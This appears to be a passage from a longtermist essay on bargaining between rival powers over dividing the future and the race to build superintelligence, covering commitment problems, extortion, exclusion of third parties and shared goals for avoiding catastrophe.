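An actor that does not aim at the general good may sign an agreement and then break it. In the 60/40 example, A gains from cheating only if that raises its chance of winning a fight from 60% to more than 75%, and B only if it raises its own chance from 40% to more than 50%. Inspectors can therefore miss some violations, as long as they notice cheating before it shifts the odds that far. This may be possible with missiles and much harder with a new algorithm.

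A and B could also divide resources in stages, so that a side that cheated early would lose its later instalments. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could eventually make contracts unbreakable. Such contracts would help with trades between galaxies, but they would come too late for an agreement about who builds superintelligence first. Until then, the commitment problem remains, and agreements are safest when each side can still punish the other for breaking them.

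Even an agreement that both sides keep could do harm by making A's share permanent. Suppose that, without a settlement, B might peacefully outgrow A and get 60% of the future. If B did not succeed, the two would fight on the original terms. With the values from the share model, peaceful success would be worth 0.52, settling now 0.38, and fighting about 0.30. Waiting would then be better if the chance of peaceful success were above about 35%. A longtermist who expects B to grow quickly and A to stay calm should therefore be slow to recommend a final division. A temporary agreement would avoid much of this harm, though A might refuse one if it expected to be weaker when the agreement expired.

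A and B might also divide power between themselves and leave everyone else out. The 60/40 split gives nothing to C, which held 15% of the world's power in the original example and could start a war of its own. Excluding C would also mean that any good values held only by its people have no influence.

Agreements may also reward threats. This objection is hard to answer because A's 60% partly reflects what it could do in a fight. If A deliberately made fighting more destructive, raising the chance of losing everything from 20% to 50%, B could expect only 20% from a fight and might give up half of its 40% share to avoid one. A's own prospects in a fight would fall too, from 48% to 30%, but B would suffer more from this if A seemed not to care. Giving in once could also encourage C to try the same thing.

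B could try to compensate A only for concessions that require A to give up something it values. If A wants to settle a star system, compensating it for staying away is an ordinary trade. But if A would fill the system with suffering only to extract compensation, compensating it for holding back rewards extortion. To tell these cases apart in practice, B would have to know what A would have done if nobody had offered it anything, and A has a strong incentive to mislead B about this.

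These difficulties are smaller when the aim is only to avoid catastrophe. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two moral views, each with a ranked list of improvements to the world. The lists may match near the top, where they include curing disease and ending extreme poverty, and then diverge closer to each view's ideal future. Preventing extinction belongs near the top of almost any such list, even a selfish one, so rivals can share maxipok's goal. If A and B agreed on that first, they could still bargain about galaxies later.

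The Baruch Plan shows that rivals with a shared interest in survival can still fail to agree if the proposed remedy would change who is strongest. The easiest measures to agree on are likely to be ones that protect both sides and barely affect their relative power, such as warnings about accidents, methods for testing dangerous models and controls on engineered viruses. Slowing the race to AGI is harder because the leader and the side catching up would give up different things in a pause, and they would have to bargain over that difference.
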